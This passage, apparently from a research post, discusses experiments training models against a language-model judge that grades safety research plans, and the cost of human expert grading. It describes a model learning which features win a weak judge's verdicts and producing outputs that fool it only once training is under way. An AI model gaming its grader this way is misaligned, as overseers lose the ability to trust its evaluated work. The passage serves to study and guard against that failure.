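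Both experiments used only one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model. Human experts would probably give less consistent feedback, given how often safety researchers disagree about research proposals. They would also take much longer. Direct training used on the order of 100,000 expert grades, and even a tenth of that would take people around 5,000 hours at half an hour per plan.

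Ye and Benton used grades rather than an anchor, and subtracting a respected plan's grade from each of them would not have changed the training. Having the grader compare each plan directly with the respected one would have changed the rewards, but the verdicts would still have come from a weak judge, and the model could have learned which features won them. Training against an anchor should therefore also need fresh feedback. Experts would have to compare the model's latest work with the anchor regularly, and the developer would have to retrain the judge on their verdicts. Testing the judge only before training would not reveal the problem, because the outputs that fool it may not exist yet.
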